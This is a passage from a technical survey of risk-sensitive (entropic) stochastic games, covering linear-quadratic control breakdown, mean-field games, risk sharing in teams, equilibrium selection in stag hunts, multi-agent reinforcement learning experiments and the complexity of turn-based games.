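With bounded costs, ℓ can be any constant above the largest cost. With unbounded costs, ℓ(s) minus the largest cost in state s must tend to infinity. The reason is the same as in the geometric example. If a spell costs 1 per unit of time and ends at rate κ, the exponential value of its cost is finite only for θ < κ.

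The drift condition is easier to satisfy than its discrete-time counterpart because jump rates can grow with the state. In a queue where customers arrive at a constant rate, each leaves independently at rate κ, and the cost is the number present, the condition holds whenever κ > θ. However, the theorem also requires a state from which the game can jump directly to every other state. The queue does not meet this requirement if customers arrive one at a time, but it could if, for example, groups of any size arrived when it was empty.

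### Players who act only when the state changes

In a semi-Markov game, the players choose actions only when the state changes, and the time until the next change can have a distribution other than the exponential. *Zero and Non-zero Sum Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Games* reduces the long-run average problem to a discrete-time game with one step per visit to a state. For a candidate average cost g, the cost of a visit in the discrete game is

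D_g(s, a, b) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ(cost of the visit − g × length of the visit))].

The correct g makes the long-run average of this discrete game zero. Raising g lowers every D_g, so bisection can find the correct g. Because players keep their actions for the whole visit, their randomising again adds risk, and the equation exponentiates costs before averaging over actions.

The theorem for zero-sum games assumes finitely many states, compact action sets, continuity in the actions, irreducibility, and a fixed upper limit on how long each visit to a state lasts. The last condition rules out exponential waiting times, so the theorem does not cover the jump chains above. The Nash theorem needs further assumptions.

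The certainty equivalent depends on the whole distribution of visit lengths, not just the mean. Suppose a machine alternates between running, which takes exactly one hour and costs nothing, and repair, which takes one hour on average and costs 1 per hour. The mean cost is 0.5 per hour. At θ = 1, the certainty equivalent per hour is 0.50 if every repair takes exactly one hour, 0.51 if repairs take 0.5 or 1.5 hours with equal probability, and 0.57 if repair times are exponential.

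### Quadratic costs and Gaussian noise

Let x be normal with mean m and variance s², and let the cost be x²/2. To find the exponential value, we integrate

exp(θx²/2 − (x − m)²/(2s²))

and divide by the normal density's usual constant. The exponent is quadratic in x, with leading coefficient −(1 − θs²)/(2s²). If θs² < 1, completing the square gives a normal tilted distribution with mean m/(1 − θs²) and variance s²/(1 − θs²), and the certainty equivalent is

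m²/(2(1 − θs²)) − ln(1 − θs²)/(2θ).

If θs² ≥ 1, the exponential of the cost grows too fast for the normal density to offset it, and the certainty equivalent is infinite. With s² = 1 and θ = 0.5, the first term is m² instead of the risk-neutral m²/2. The second term, which the player can't influence, rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

This formula is all we need to solve a linear-quadratic control problem. Suppose that x′ = x + u + w, where u is the control and the noise w has variance 1. Each step costs (x² + u²)/2, and the final state costs x²/2. If the certainty equivalent from the next step on is px²/2 plus a constant, one step backwards works as follows:

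1. Account for the noise by replacing p with p̃ = p/(1 − θp).
2. Minimise u²/2 + p̃(x + u)²/2, which gives u = −x p̃/(1 + p̃).
3. Replace p with 1 + p̃/(1 + p̃) and repeat.

Without the first step, this is the ordinary Riccati recursion of risk-neutral control. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) gives the matrix version, in which an extra matrix P̃ₜ plays the role of p̃ and equals Pₜ when the risk parameter is zero. Over a long horizon, the example settles at:

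| θ | Share of x corrected at each step | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 1 | infinite |

### Where the Riccati recursion breaks down

The recursion fails once θp reaches 1, because the certainty equivalent is then infinite whatever the controller does. Since p increases with the number of steps left, the critical θ falls as the horizon grows, from 1 for one step to 0.59 for two and 0.52 for three, and it tends to 0.5. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the established name "neurotic breakdown" for an infinite cost caused by a large risk parameter. In "euphoric breakdown", the cost is minus infinity. This can happen to a risk-seeking player if costs have no lower bound, but not in the example, where costs are never negative.

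The critical value also depends on what the controller can observe. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* gives a condition for controls chosen in advance:

 the product of θ, the noise variance and λ must be below 1, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that expresses the total state cost as a quadratic function of the noise. Applied to the example, the condition in this 2019 paper gives a critical θ of 1 for one step, 0.38 for two, 0.20 for three and only 0.02 for ten. A controller who observes the state and reacts to it can therefore tolerate a much larger θ, because each correction stops earlier noise from accumulating.

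For long-run averages, *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) links the absence of breakdown to a finite principal eigenvalue, the same quantity that gives the average cost of a jump chain.

In continuous time, the control and noise terms appear side by side. With dx = u dt + dw, where w is now standard Brownian motion, and a cost rate of (x² + u²)/2, the coefficient p with time t left satisfies

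dp/dt = 1 − (1 − θ)p².

The 1 in the bracket comes from the control and the θ from the noise. *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games* (2012) has the same subtraction in matrix form. For θ < 1, p stays bounded. At θ = 2 with no final cost, p = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2 ≈ 1.57, so the problem has a finite value only over horizons shorter than that.

### Noise as an opponent

The quadratic term in the Gaussian formula is also the value of a deterministic problem. For positive θ with θs² < 1,

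m²/(2(1 − θs²)) = max over w of { (m + w)²/2 − w²/(2θs²) }.

This is the dual formula for the certainty equivalent, restricted to shifts of the mean. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by w gives a relative entropy of w²/(2s²), which is penalized at a rate of 1/θ per unit. The logarithmic term in the Gaussian formula doesn't depend on m, so dropping it doesn't change the best control.

Repeating the argument at every step gives Jacobson's equivalence, in which the risk-averse controller acts as if an opponent chose each disturbance w to raise the cost, subject to the penalty. In the example at θ = 0.4, the controller corrects 88% of the deviation but plans as if the opponent would then push the state back to 47% of the original deviation. At breakdown, the penalty is too small to stop the opponent from raising the cost without limit. For negative θ, the maximum becomes a minimum and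 the penalty changes sign, so the second player cooperates with the controller.

### Several players with separate risk parameters

A one-step example shows how risk parameters interact in the two-player linear-quadratic setting of Klompstra's *Nash equilibria in risk-sensitive dynamic games* (2000). Both players can push the state, so that x′ = x + u₁ + u₂ + w with s² = 1, and player i pays (x′² + uᵢ²)/2. By the Gaussian formula, player i puts a weight of kᵢ = 1/(1 − θᵢ) on the squared mean of x′. In equilibrium,

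uᵢ = −kᵢ x/(1 + k₁ + k₂).

If both players are risk-neutral, each corrects a third of x. If θ₁ rises to 0.5, player 1 corrects half and player 2 only a quarter. Player 2 leaves more of the correction to the cautious player and ends up with a lower cost.

Over several steps, each player has a Riccati recursion that contains the other's control rule, so the recursions must be solved together. *Deep Fictitious Play for Finding Markovian Nash Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) includes an N-player continuous-time game in which player i has θᵢ = 0.6 + 0.02i. N coupled matrix Riccati equations give its equilibrium. Duncan's *Some Risk Sensitive Linear-Exponential-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* obtains explicit equilibrium strategies without solving HJI equations, including when all players receive the same incomplete observations of the state.

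Nonlinear games rarely have explicit solutions. *Nash equilibria of risk-sensitive nonlinear stochastic differential games* (Başar, 1999) therefore starts from simpler cases. The dynamics and costs contain parameters, and at certain values the game either reduces to a single risk-sensitive control problem or separates into several independent ones. Each control problem is equivalent to a zero-sum differential game and is easier to solve than the original game. Başar then studies how the equilibrium changes as the parameters move away from those values. The results apply only to games near these simple cases, such as those with weak interaction between the players.

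*Nonzero-sum risk-sensitive stochastic differential games* (Ghosh et al., 2016) studies diffusions over an infinite horizon. It uses coupled equations to prove that, under certain conditions, equilibria exist in Markov strategies for discounted costs and in stationary strategies for average costs.

### Large populations on a network

With many players, the coupled Riccati equations become too large to solve directly, so a mean-field approximation replaces the other players with their average, as in discrete time. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (Djehiche and Tembine, 2014) shows that a unique equilibrium exists if both the horizon and the risk parameter are small enough.

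*Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Graphon Mean-Field Games* (Chen and Huang, 2026) lets players occupy different positions in a network. Player i's costs and dynamics depend on (1/N) Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ, a weighted average of the players' states, where gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j. As N grows, the network approaches a graphon, a function g(α, β) that gives the link strength between positions α and β. The model suits dense networks because, with the factor 1/N, the influence of only ten neighbours on a player would vanish in the limit.

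All players have the same risk parameter θ > 0. In the limit, a player at position α uses the control

u = −R⁻¹Bᵀ(Πx + S_α),

where B describes the effect of the control on the state and R its cost. The matrix Π solves a Riccati equation and is the same for everyone, while S_α depends on the player's position through the average state of the neighbours. That average in turn depends on everyone's controls, so the two have to be consistent. Chen and Huang prove that a unique consistent solution exists under either a contraction condition, which typically holds only over short horizons, or a monotonicity condition.

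To prevent breakdown, they assume that BR⁻¹Bᵀ − 2θσσᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, where σ describes how the noise enters. (The 2 appears because their costs omit the factor 1/2.) This condition is strong because it fails for every positive θ, however short the horizon, if noise affects any direction that the control cannot directly push. For example, it fails for a vehicle whose controller sets only the acceleration while noise also disturbs the position.

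Their main theorem is that if every player in an N-player game uses the limiting control, no one can lower their exponential value by more than ε by deviating, even if the deviating player observes everyone's state. Here ε tends to zero as N grows, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Wang and Huang had earlier proved a bound proportional to 1/N for risk-sensitive linear-quadratic mean-field games, using a method that relies on symmetry between the players, which a network lacks.

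Unbounded costs make the proof difficult, because a small mean-square error in the approximation does not imply a small error in the exponential value. Suppose the approximation understates a player's cost by N with probability e^(−N) and is otherwise exact. The mean-square error, N²e^(−N), tends to zero as N grows. But if the approximate cost is zero and θ = 1, the true exponential value tends to 2, while the approximate value is 1. Chen and Huang therefore bound the expected exponential of the error directly.

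The monotonicity condition limits the kinds of interaction the theorem covers. When states are one-dimensional and the neighbours' average affects a player's costs but not the dynamics, the condition excludes players who want to stay close to a positive multiple of that average, as in models of herding or conformity. It allows players who want to offset their neighbours, such as producers who cut output when others expand.

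## Games in which the players share a reward

If all players earn the same reward, nobody can gain at another's expense, but players with different risk parameters may still prefer different gambles. Even players with identical preferences can get stuck in an equilibrium that they all like less than another one.

### One reward and one risk parameter

Suppose that all players receive the same reward r(s, a, b), have the same γ and observe the state. They can then act as one decision maker who chooses the joint action (a, b). In the exponential Shapley equation, the best joint action replaces the solution of the matrix game in each state, so the players don't need to randomise. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. The reduction also doesn't work if each player sees only part of the state, because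 the best joint action may depend on information that no single player has.

The optimal plan is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone produces another joint plan, which cannot be better. But not every equilibrium is optimal. Suppose both players receive 4 if they both choose A, 3 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, a player who switches alone lowers the reward from 3 to 0, so (B, B) is an equilibrium at every γ. A planner would choose (A, A), but players who learn or choose separately might end up at (B, B).

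### One reward, different risk parameters

Players with different parameters rank sure amounts the same way, but not gambles. In the earlier lottery with a prize of 40, a player with γ = −0.1 prefers the sure payment of 1, and a player with γ = 0.1 prefers the lottery. If both receive whatever the team receives, the team's choice depends on the rules of the game. The team takes the sure payment if both players must agree to the lottery, and plays the lottery if either player can commit the team to it.

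A compromise is harder to compute than either player's own optimum. If both players are risk-averse, an efficient plan (one that no other plan improves on for one player without hurting the other) minimises a weighted sum

λ₁ E[exp(γ₁X)] + λ₂ E[exp(γ₂X)],

where X is the team's total reward. Once the team has collected an amount R, the weights on the rest of the game are λ₁ exp(γ₁R) and λ₂ exp(γ₂R). With γ₁ = −1 and γ₂ = −0.1, collecting 5 reduces player 1's relative weight by a factor of 90. An efficient plan therefore has to keep track of the running total, which a single exponential criterion avoids.

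### Dividing the reward

The conflict disappears if risk-averse players can divide the total and make binding side payments. A sure payment moves certainty equivalents one for one, so an efficient division maximises their sum. Write τᵢ = 1/|γᵢ| for player i's risk tolerance, τ for the sum of all tolerances, and Xᵢ for player i's share of X. By the dual formula, every distribution Q satisfies

Σ ρ(Xᵢ; γᵢ) ≤ Σ { E_Q[Xᵢ] + τᵢ D(Q‖P) } = E_Q[X] + τ D(Q‖P).

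Minimising the right-hand side over Q gives

Σ ρ(Xᵢ; γᵢ) ≤ ρ(X; −1/τ).

The players attain this bound by splitting the reward in proportion to their risk tolerances, Xᵢ = (τᵢ/τ)X, because player i then values their share at (τᵢ/τ) ρ(X; −1/τ). The group therefore acts like one player whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances.

For example, let γ₁ = −1 and γ₂ = −1/3. The tolerances are then 1 and 3, and the group's parameter is −1/4. A project gains 3 or loses 1.5 with equal probability.

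| Division of the project | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to player 1 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.82 |
| All to player 2 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Half each | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| One quarter to player 1, the rest to player 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Neither player would take on the project alone, but together they should. An even split wastes almost all of the gain.

The rule goes back to Robert Wilson's 1968 article *The Theory of Syndicates*. *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) extended it to players with the same beliefs but other utility functions. For these players, the sum of tolerances, each measured at risk-free consumption, describes the group only approximately. With most utilities, a group's preference between gambles can also depend on how it splits the proceeds. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*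 shows that the preference never depends on the split only if the members' utilities belong to a family called HARA, which includes exponential utilities.

If the players disagree about the odds, they add side bets to their proportional shares. The group's probabilities are then a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, weighted by risk tolerance and rescaled. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson on this case by showing that when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a group to act as one player.

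In a Markov game, the players can split the reward in the same proportions at every step, because discounting shrinks every γᵢ by the same factor. With these shares, all players rank joint plans the same way, so the game reduces to one with a single reward and a single parameter. This reduction requires that everyone's γ is known and that everyone is risk-averse. Suppose player 1 is risk-averse with γ = −0.1 and player 2 is risk-seeking with γ = 1. They can make a bet in which player 1 pays player 2 a very large amount with a small probability p. The bet adds about 9 ln(1/p) to the sum of their certainty equivalents. This amount grows without limit as p shrinks, so there is no best division.

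### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunters prefer the same outcome, although they don't fully share the reward. Because hare is safe, the choice to hunt stag depends on how much each hunter trusts the other to do the same.

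A hunter who believes that the partner will hunt stag with probability x should do the same if ρ ≥ 3 for the resulting gamble between 4 and 0. This requires

x ≥ (exp(3γ) − 1)/(exp(4γ) − 1),

which is 0.968 at γ = −1, 0.75 in the limit γ = 0 and 0.356 at γ = 1.

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria at every γ. More generally, if a game has no chance moves, pure strategies lead to a sure total, whose certainty equivalent is the total itself. The pure equilibria are therefore the same for every γ, and risk attitude can only affect which of them the players reach. With chance moves, the pure equilibria can depend on γ. If a joint hunt fails with probability 0.1 and then pays 0, its mean is still 3.6, but its certainty equivalent at γ = −1 is only 2.15. Both hunting stag would then no longer be an equilibrium for two hunters with γ = −1.

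### Selection in large populations

In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) prove how γ affects equilibrium selection when agents from a large population meet at random. At each step, one agent reconsiders its action and usually chooses the best response to the current population, but sometimes makes a mistake. The certainty equivalent accounts only for uncertainty about which opponent the agent will meet. As mistakes become rarer, the population's long-run distribution typically concentrates on one equilibrium, which is called stochastically stable.

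In one version, all mistakes are equally likely, so the stable equilibrium is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. In the stag hunt above with γ = 0, hare is stable because three quarters of a population of hare hunters must switch by mistake before stag becomes the best response, while only one quarter of a population of stag hunters must switch before hare does. Stag becomes stable when the share of stag hunters needed to make stag the best response falls below 1/2, which happens above γ = 0.61. In the second version, called logit choice, mistakes that lose more reward are less likely, and by their theorem stag becomes stable at about γ = 0.90.

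These results describe the very long run. With 100 agents and γ = 1, stag is stable in both versions, but moving from hare to stag still takes 36 mistakes in the first version, so a population that starts with hare could keep playing it for any realistic period.

The theorem also identifies games in which risk attitude doesn't affect selection. If one equilibrium has at least as high a payoff as the other, and its action has at least as good a worst case, then it is stable at every γ, provided one of the two comparisons is strict. The earlier game with a fully shared reward of 4, 3 or 0 meets this condition because a mismatch gives both players the same reward. But in the stag hunt, only the hunter who chose stag suffers from a mismatch.

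For games with more actions, Mohammadi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for large populations to select a particular action in the version with equally likely mistakes. If the payoff from coordinating on one action exceeds every payoff available from any other action by at least δ, large populations select that action for γ above ln(2)/δ. For the stag hunt this bound is 0.69, close to the exact threshold of 0.61. A similar bound applies to very risk-averse agents and an action whose worst case is good enough. In a four-action example, these conditions guarantee that large populations select the highest-paying equilibrium for γ above 0.231 and the safest one for γ below −0.347. The stationary distribution they computed for 20 agents shows the same shift.

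They also simulated two populations of 100 agents that prefer different equilibria, with 250 runs of 1,500 revisions for each pair of risk parameters. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended near its preferred equilibrium. The γ at which this happened depended on the second population's parameter. The simulations provide little evidence about long-run stability, because at the chosen noise level a mistake has a probability of about 0.000045 per revision, so only about 7% of runs would contain even one. They mainly show where best responses lead from an even start.

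### Independent learners

*Risk-attitudes, Trust, and Emergence of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Noorani and Baras, 2022) reports a learning experiment on the same question, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (Noorani, 2023) gives the fullest account of it. Two agents play 100 rounds of a stag hunt per episode, observe the previous round's actions, and adjust small neural networks without communicating. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If only one hunts stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each agent exponentiates its reward over the whole episode, so its criterion covers the randomness of its own actions and the other player's.

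Risk-neutral agents settled on hunting hare by episode 2,500. Risk-averse agents also settled on hare, and did so sooner at γ = −1 than at γ = −0.25. Risk-seeking agents were both hunting stag within ten episodes at γ = 1. At γ = 0.25, one agent hunted stag half the time and the other never did, which is not an equilibrium. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a systematic review, summarises the experiment as showing that an exponential criterion encourages coordination, but it did so only for sufficiently risk-seeking agents.

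The result at γ = 0.25 also differs from the evolutionary theory, which selects stag in this game for γ above about 0.20 when mistakes are equally likely. The two are not directly comparable, because the theory describes a long-run limit and the result comes from a finite training run with a particular start. Noorani shows one pair of learning curves per setting, with no averages over repeated runs. The learning rule also multiplies each update by γ exp(γR), where R is the remaining reward and can reach 500 without discounting. Changing γ therefore changes the size of the updates enormously, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

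*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which all players receive the same reward. At each step, it applies a risk-seeking certainty equivalent to the randomness of all players' actions but takes an ordinary average over transitions. By the dual formula, a player evaluates the current joint policy as if everyone might deviate from it in ways that increase the shared return, with a penalty for the relative entropy of the deviation from the current policy.

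This optimism affects learning but does not change the value of a deterministic policy, because such a policy has no randomness in its actions to exponentiate. Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is a stationary point of their learning objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Learning can therefore still stop at a poor equilibrium, and whether optimism helps avoid one is an empirical question.

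In the first test, two agents move on a small grid where the position with the highest reward is next to positions with a penalty of −10. Another position has a lower reward but is safer if the partner moves unpredictably. Risk-neutral learners concentrated on the safer position, and optimistic learners on the one with the highest reward. The second test, in which two agents balance a ball on a table, gives weaker evidence. Over ten random seeds, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6, while ordinary independent learning averaged 167.1 with a standard deviation of 4.1. The means differ by only about 1.5 standard errors.

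Their sample-based algorithm assumes deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the same update would also exponentiate the environment's randomness, making players optimistic about chance as well as about each other. *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that controls the two attitudes separately, so an agent can be optimistic about teammates, who can adapt, without being equally optimistic about chance.

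*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a repeated stag hunt with 3,000 training episodes. The risk-seeking learner kept cooperating, the risk-averse one switched to hunting hare, and a standard algorithm hunted stag about 63% of the time. This adds little to the evidence about preferences, because the risk parameter also changes how strongly the learner reacts to noisy gradients, and the paper labels the value 1 as risk-seeking in one experiment and risk-averse in another.

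### When risk aversion helps cooperation

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. In their games, players share a reward, but each player's effort reduces only that player's own payoff. The certainty equivalent applies only to the randomness of the partners' actions. Each player also receives a bonus for randomising, weighted by ε, so the solution is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

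In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. If they push with forces a₁ and a₂, each loses (a₁ + a₂ − 1)²/2 for missing the target and aᵢ²/2 for its own effort. In equilibrium, each robot's force is normally distributed with variance ε/2 and mean

1/(3 − |γ|ε/2).

This follows from the Gaussian formula for quadratic costs, where the partner's randomising is the noise. At ε = 1, the mean force rises from 0.33 for risk-neutral robots to 0.40 at γ = −1, which is also the best common force. Risk-neutral robots use less force than this because each ignores the benefit of its effort to the other. If the robots are more risk-averse than γ = −1, they get closer to the target but use too much effort.

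Qu and colleagues prove that in a class of quadratic games, the expected shared reward rises with risk aversion until the certainty equivalent becomes infinite. For symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, they prove that enough risk aversion rules out any given amount of free-riding, measured as the difference between the players' expected effort costs. Both effects depend on ε. Without it, the robots would play a pure equilibrium and push with a force of 1/3 at every γ.

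A risk-averse player favours the action whose payoff depends less on the partner, which in a stag hunt is hunting hare. In another of their examples, that action is contributing. Each player receives 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. A contributor therefore always gets 0.6, while a player who does not contribute gets 1 or 0 depending on the partner. Leaving aside the bonus for randomising, contributing is best as long as the partner's probability of contributing is at most 0.71 at γ = −1, 0.60 at γ = 0 and 0.48 at γ = 1.

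*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) supports this explanation, because it also studies aversion to the partner's behaviour, but in a stag hunt. Hunting hare gives a reward of 2, and hunting stag together gives each player 4. The more risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the less averse ones hunted stag and got about 60. When the researchers perturbed the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

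In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, the main benefit of risk aversion is also robustness to new partners. In a cooking game with a shared reward for delivering ingredients and private costs for moving, one of the standard learners ended up free-riding in all 30 training runs. Standard learners also did much worse when paired with agents from other runs. Risk-averse learners shared the work and did about as well with new partners as with familiar ones. In a game of tag, risk aversion slightly reduced performance in training but improved it with unfamiliar partners and opponents.

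They also trained pairs of small language models to debate school-level mathematics problems, counting an answer as correct only if both models gave it. Risk-averse training raised accuracy for all six pairs of different models, by between 1.7 and 13.8 percentage points. A model can often solve these problems without its partner, so the pair can still do well when each model relies less on the other, unlike in a stag hunt.

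## Computing exact solutions in games played in turns

In a turn-based game, only one player chooses at each state, so the matrix game in the Shapley equation reduces to a maximum or a minimum, and players don't need to randomise. When two players have opposed interests, each has an optimal strategy that fixes one action per state. Finding such a strategy exactly can still be hard, because exponentials turn whole-number rewards into irrational numbers. With more players, equilibria still exist, but some basic questions about them are undecidable.

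### Total reward as a chance of being stopped

Baier and colleagues study two players on a finite set of states, where each visit to state s gives a non-negative reward r(s). Player 1 has a negative γ and maximises the certainty equivalent of the undiscounted total reward over an infinite horizon, while player 2 minimises it. Each visit to s multiplies the exponential value by exp(γr(s)), which lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a survival probability, as in the finite game. We add a sink state that ends the game, and let every visit to s lead there with probability 1 − exp(γr(s)). The exponential value of the original game is the probability that the new game never reaches the sink. Player 1 therefore tries to reach the sink, and player 2 tries to avoid it.

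In Baier and colleagues' example, player 1 chooses between a sure total reward of 6 and a gamble that gives a total of 2 or infinity with equal probability. The starting state gives a reward of 2. The safe action leads to a state that gives 4 once, after which rewards end. The risky action leads either to a state that gives 2 at every step forever or to one that gives nothing. They use exponentials with base 2 and a risk aversion of 1, which corresponds to γ = −ln 2, or about −0.69, so each unit of reward halves the chance of survival.

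Under the safe action, the game survives with probability 1/64, so the certainty equivalent is log₂ 64 = 6. Under the risky action, it survives the starting state with probability 1/4 and afterwards survives only if it reaches the state without rewards. The overall survival probability is 1/8, so the certainty equivalent is log₂ 8 = 3. Player 1 therefore chooses the safe action, although the risky action has an infinite mean. For other values of γ, the risky action has a certainty equivalent of 2 + (ln 2)/|γ|, so player 1 prefers it only if |γ| is below about 0.17.

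In turn-based games of reaching a target, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. Adding the sink changes neither the actions nor who chooses them, so strategies of this kind are also optimal for the certainty equivalent. There are finitely many pairs of such strategies, and each pair turns the game into a Markov chain whose exponential values solve a system of linear equations. Comparing all the pairs is therefore a crude exact method, but 30 states with two actions each already give about a billion pairs.

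The reduction works only for non-negative rewards, because a negative reward would give a factor above 1, which cannot be a probability. Baier and colleagues leave the case of negative rewards open.

### Why the optimality equation has many solutions

The exponential value satisfies

V(s) = exp(γ r(s)) × opt over a of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where opt is a minimum at player 1's states and a maximum at player 2's. In the example, write V₁ for the starting state, V₂ for the state that pays forever, V₃ for the state without rewards and V₄ for the state that pays 4. The equations are

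V₁ = ¼ min{½V₂ + ½V₃, V₄}, V₂ = ¼V₂, V₃ = V₃, V₄ = V₃/16.

The second equation gives V₂ = 0, but the third holds for any V₃. The choice of V₃ determines the remaining values, including V₁ = V₃/64. Only V₃ = 1 is correct, because a total of zero has an exponential value of 1.

Baier and colleagues therefore fix the values at two kinds of boundary state. They set V = 1 where player 1 can get no further reward against a good opponent, and V = 0 where player 1 can secure an infinite reward with probability 1. They state that the true value is the smallest solution. This works in the example, but it fails when player 1 can wait without receiving a reward. Suppose player 1 can stay in a state with zero reward or leave it to collect a final reward of 1. The equation is V = min{V, exp(γ)}, and every number from 0 to exp(γ) solves it. The smallest solution, 0, would mean an infinite certainty equivalent,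 although player 1 can never get more than 1.

The correct solution is the largest one that is at most 1 in every state. Player 1 has to reach the sink and cannot do so by waiting. Iterating the equation from V = 1 in every state converges to this solution, because the n-th iterate is the exponential value of the game with n steps. No boundary states are needed.

The result on memoryless strategies and the complexity bounds below still hold after this correction. An algorithm can guess player 1's strategy, then find the states from which player 2 can avoid all further reward. If V is set to 1 in those states, the smallest solution is the correct one, because only player 2 still has choices.

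### Deciding whether the value reaches a threshold

The standard way to measure the difficulty of such a game is the threshold problem, which asks whether the value is at least some number t. Computing more and more digits settles the question if the value differs from t. If the two are equal, the computation never ends. An exact algorithm therefore needs an algebraic test for equality, or a guaranteed minimum gap between unequal numbers. How hard this is depends on the form of the input:

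| Input | Two players | One player |
|---|---|---|
| Any numbers definable with arithmetic and exp | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | The same |
| Base e, rational data, fixed γ | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Rational base and rational data | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| The same, with small rewards, γ and t | NP and coNP | Polynomial time |

In the general case, the threshold problem becomes a statement about real numbers that involves the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that an algorithm can decide all such statements if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture is still open and concerns the polynomial equations that numbers and their exponentials can satisfy.

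*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), which deals with decision problems under uncertain transition probabilities, explains why the conjecture is unnecessary for rational data. All exponents are then integer multiples of some fraction 1/D, so every exponential is an integer power of τ = exp(1/D). Once both players' strategies are fixed, the value equals the threshold only if τ satisfies a certain polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Since τ is transcendental, this happens only if all the coefficients cancel, which is easy to check. If they don't, computing the value to enough digits shows whether it is above or below the threshold. In the example with base e and γ = −1, the gamble is worth 2 + ln 2. This could equal a rational t only if exp(t − 2) were exactly 2, which is impossible.

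Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2025) bound the running time of this approach in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*. Known limits on how close a polynomial in e can come to zero without being zero determine how many digits are enough, so the threshold problem can be solved in at most exponential time for any fixed algebraic γ.

If the base is rational too, the exponentials are algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. With base 2, for example, a factor of 2^(−1/3) is the real solution of 2x³ = 1. The problem then becomes a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and an algorithm can decide whether the system has a real solution in a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE). Baier and colleagues do not know whether this bound can be improved, even for Markov chains, where no player makes any choices.

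The last row of the table assumes that the input length grows with the size of the rewards, γ and t, not just with their number of digits. A reward of one million takes seven digits to write, but 2^(−1,000,000) takes a million binary digits. When these quantities are small, exact arithmetic on the algebraic numbers is fast enough to solve one-player problems in polynomial time. Checking a memoryless strategy for player 1 is a one-player problem, so such a strategy is a short proof that the value reaches the threshold, which puts the threshold problem in NP. A strategy for player 2 can likewise prove that the value falls short, which puts the problem in coNP.

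A polynomial-time algorithm for two players would be a major result because it would also decide whether player 1 can reach a target with probability at least 1/2 in a turn-based game. That problem is in NP and coNP, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Baier and colleagues turn every such reachability game into an entropic game by giving player 1 a reward of 1 per step forever at the target and nothing elsewhere. The exponential value is then the probability of missing the target, so with base 2, an entropic threshold of 1 corresponds to reaching the target with probability at least 1/2.

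Approximation avoids the problem of ties but requires care with small numbers. An error of ε in the certainty equivalent changes the exponential value by a factor of exp(|γ|ε), so the exponential value must have a small relative error. For example, if the certainty equivalent is 100 and γ = −1, the exponential value is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we know only that this value is below 10⁻¹⁰, we can conclude only that the certainty equivalent exceeds 23.

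Baier and colleagues round each factor exp(γr) closely enough to keep the relative error small. For one player, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits of accuracy, the largest value of |γ|r, and the inverse of its smallest non-zero value. For two players, they guarantee only that the computation uses polynomial memory.

### Entropy games and the long-run average

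An entropy game has three participants: Despot, Tribune and People. In each turn, Despot moves first, then Tribune, and then People picks any of the available continuations. Tribune wants the number of possible histories to grow as fast as possible, and Despot wants it to grow as slowly as possible. The continuations can also carry positive weights, in which case each history counts with the product of its weights.

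Akian and colleagues give an example with three Despot states. From the second state, Tribune's best move lets People choose between the second and third states. From the third, Despot forces play back to the second. The number of histories from the second state is 2 after one turn, then 3, 5, 8 and so on. These Fibonacci numbers grow by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, per turn. From the first state, Despot can keep play there forever, so there is only one history and the growth factor is 1.

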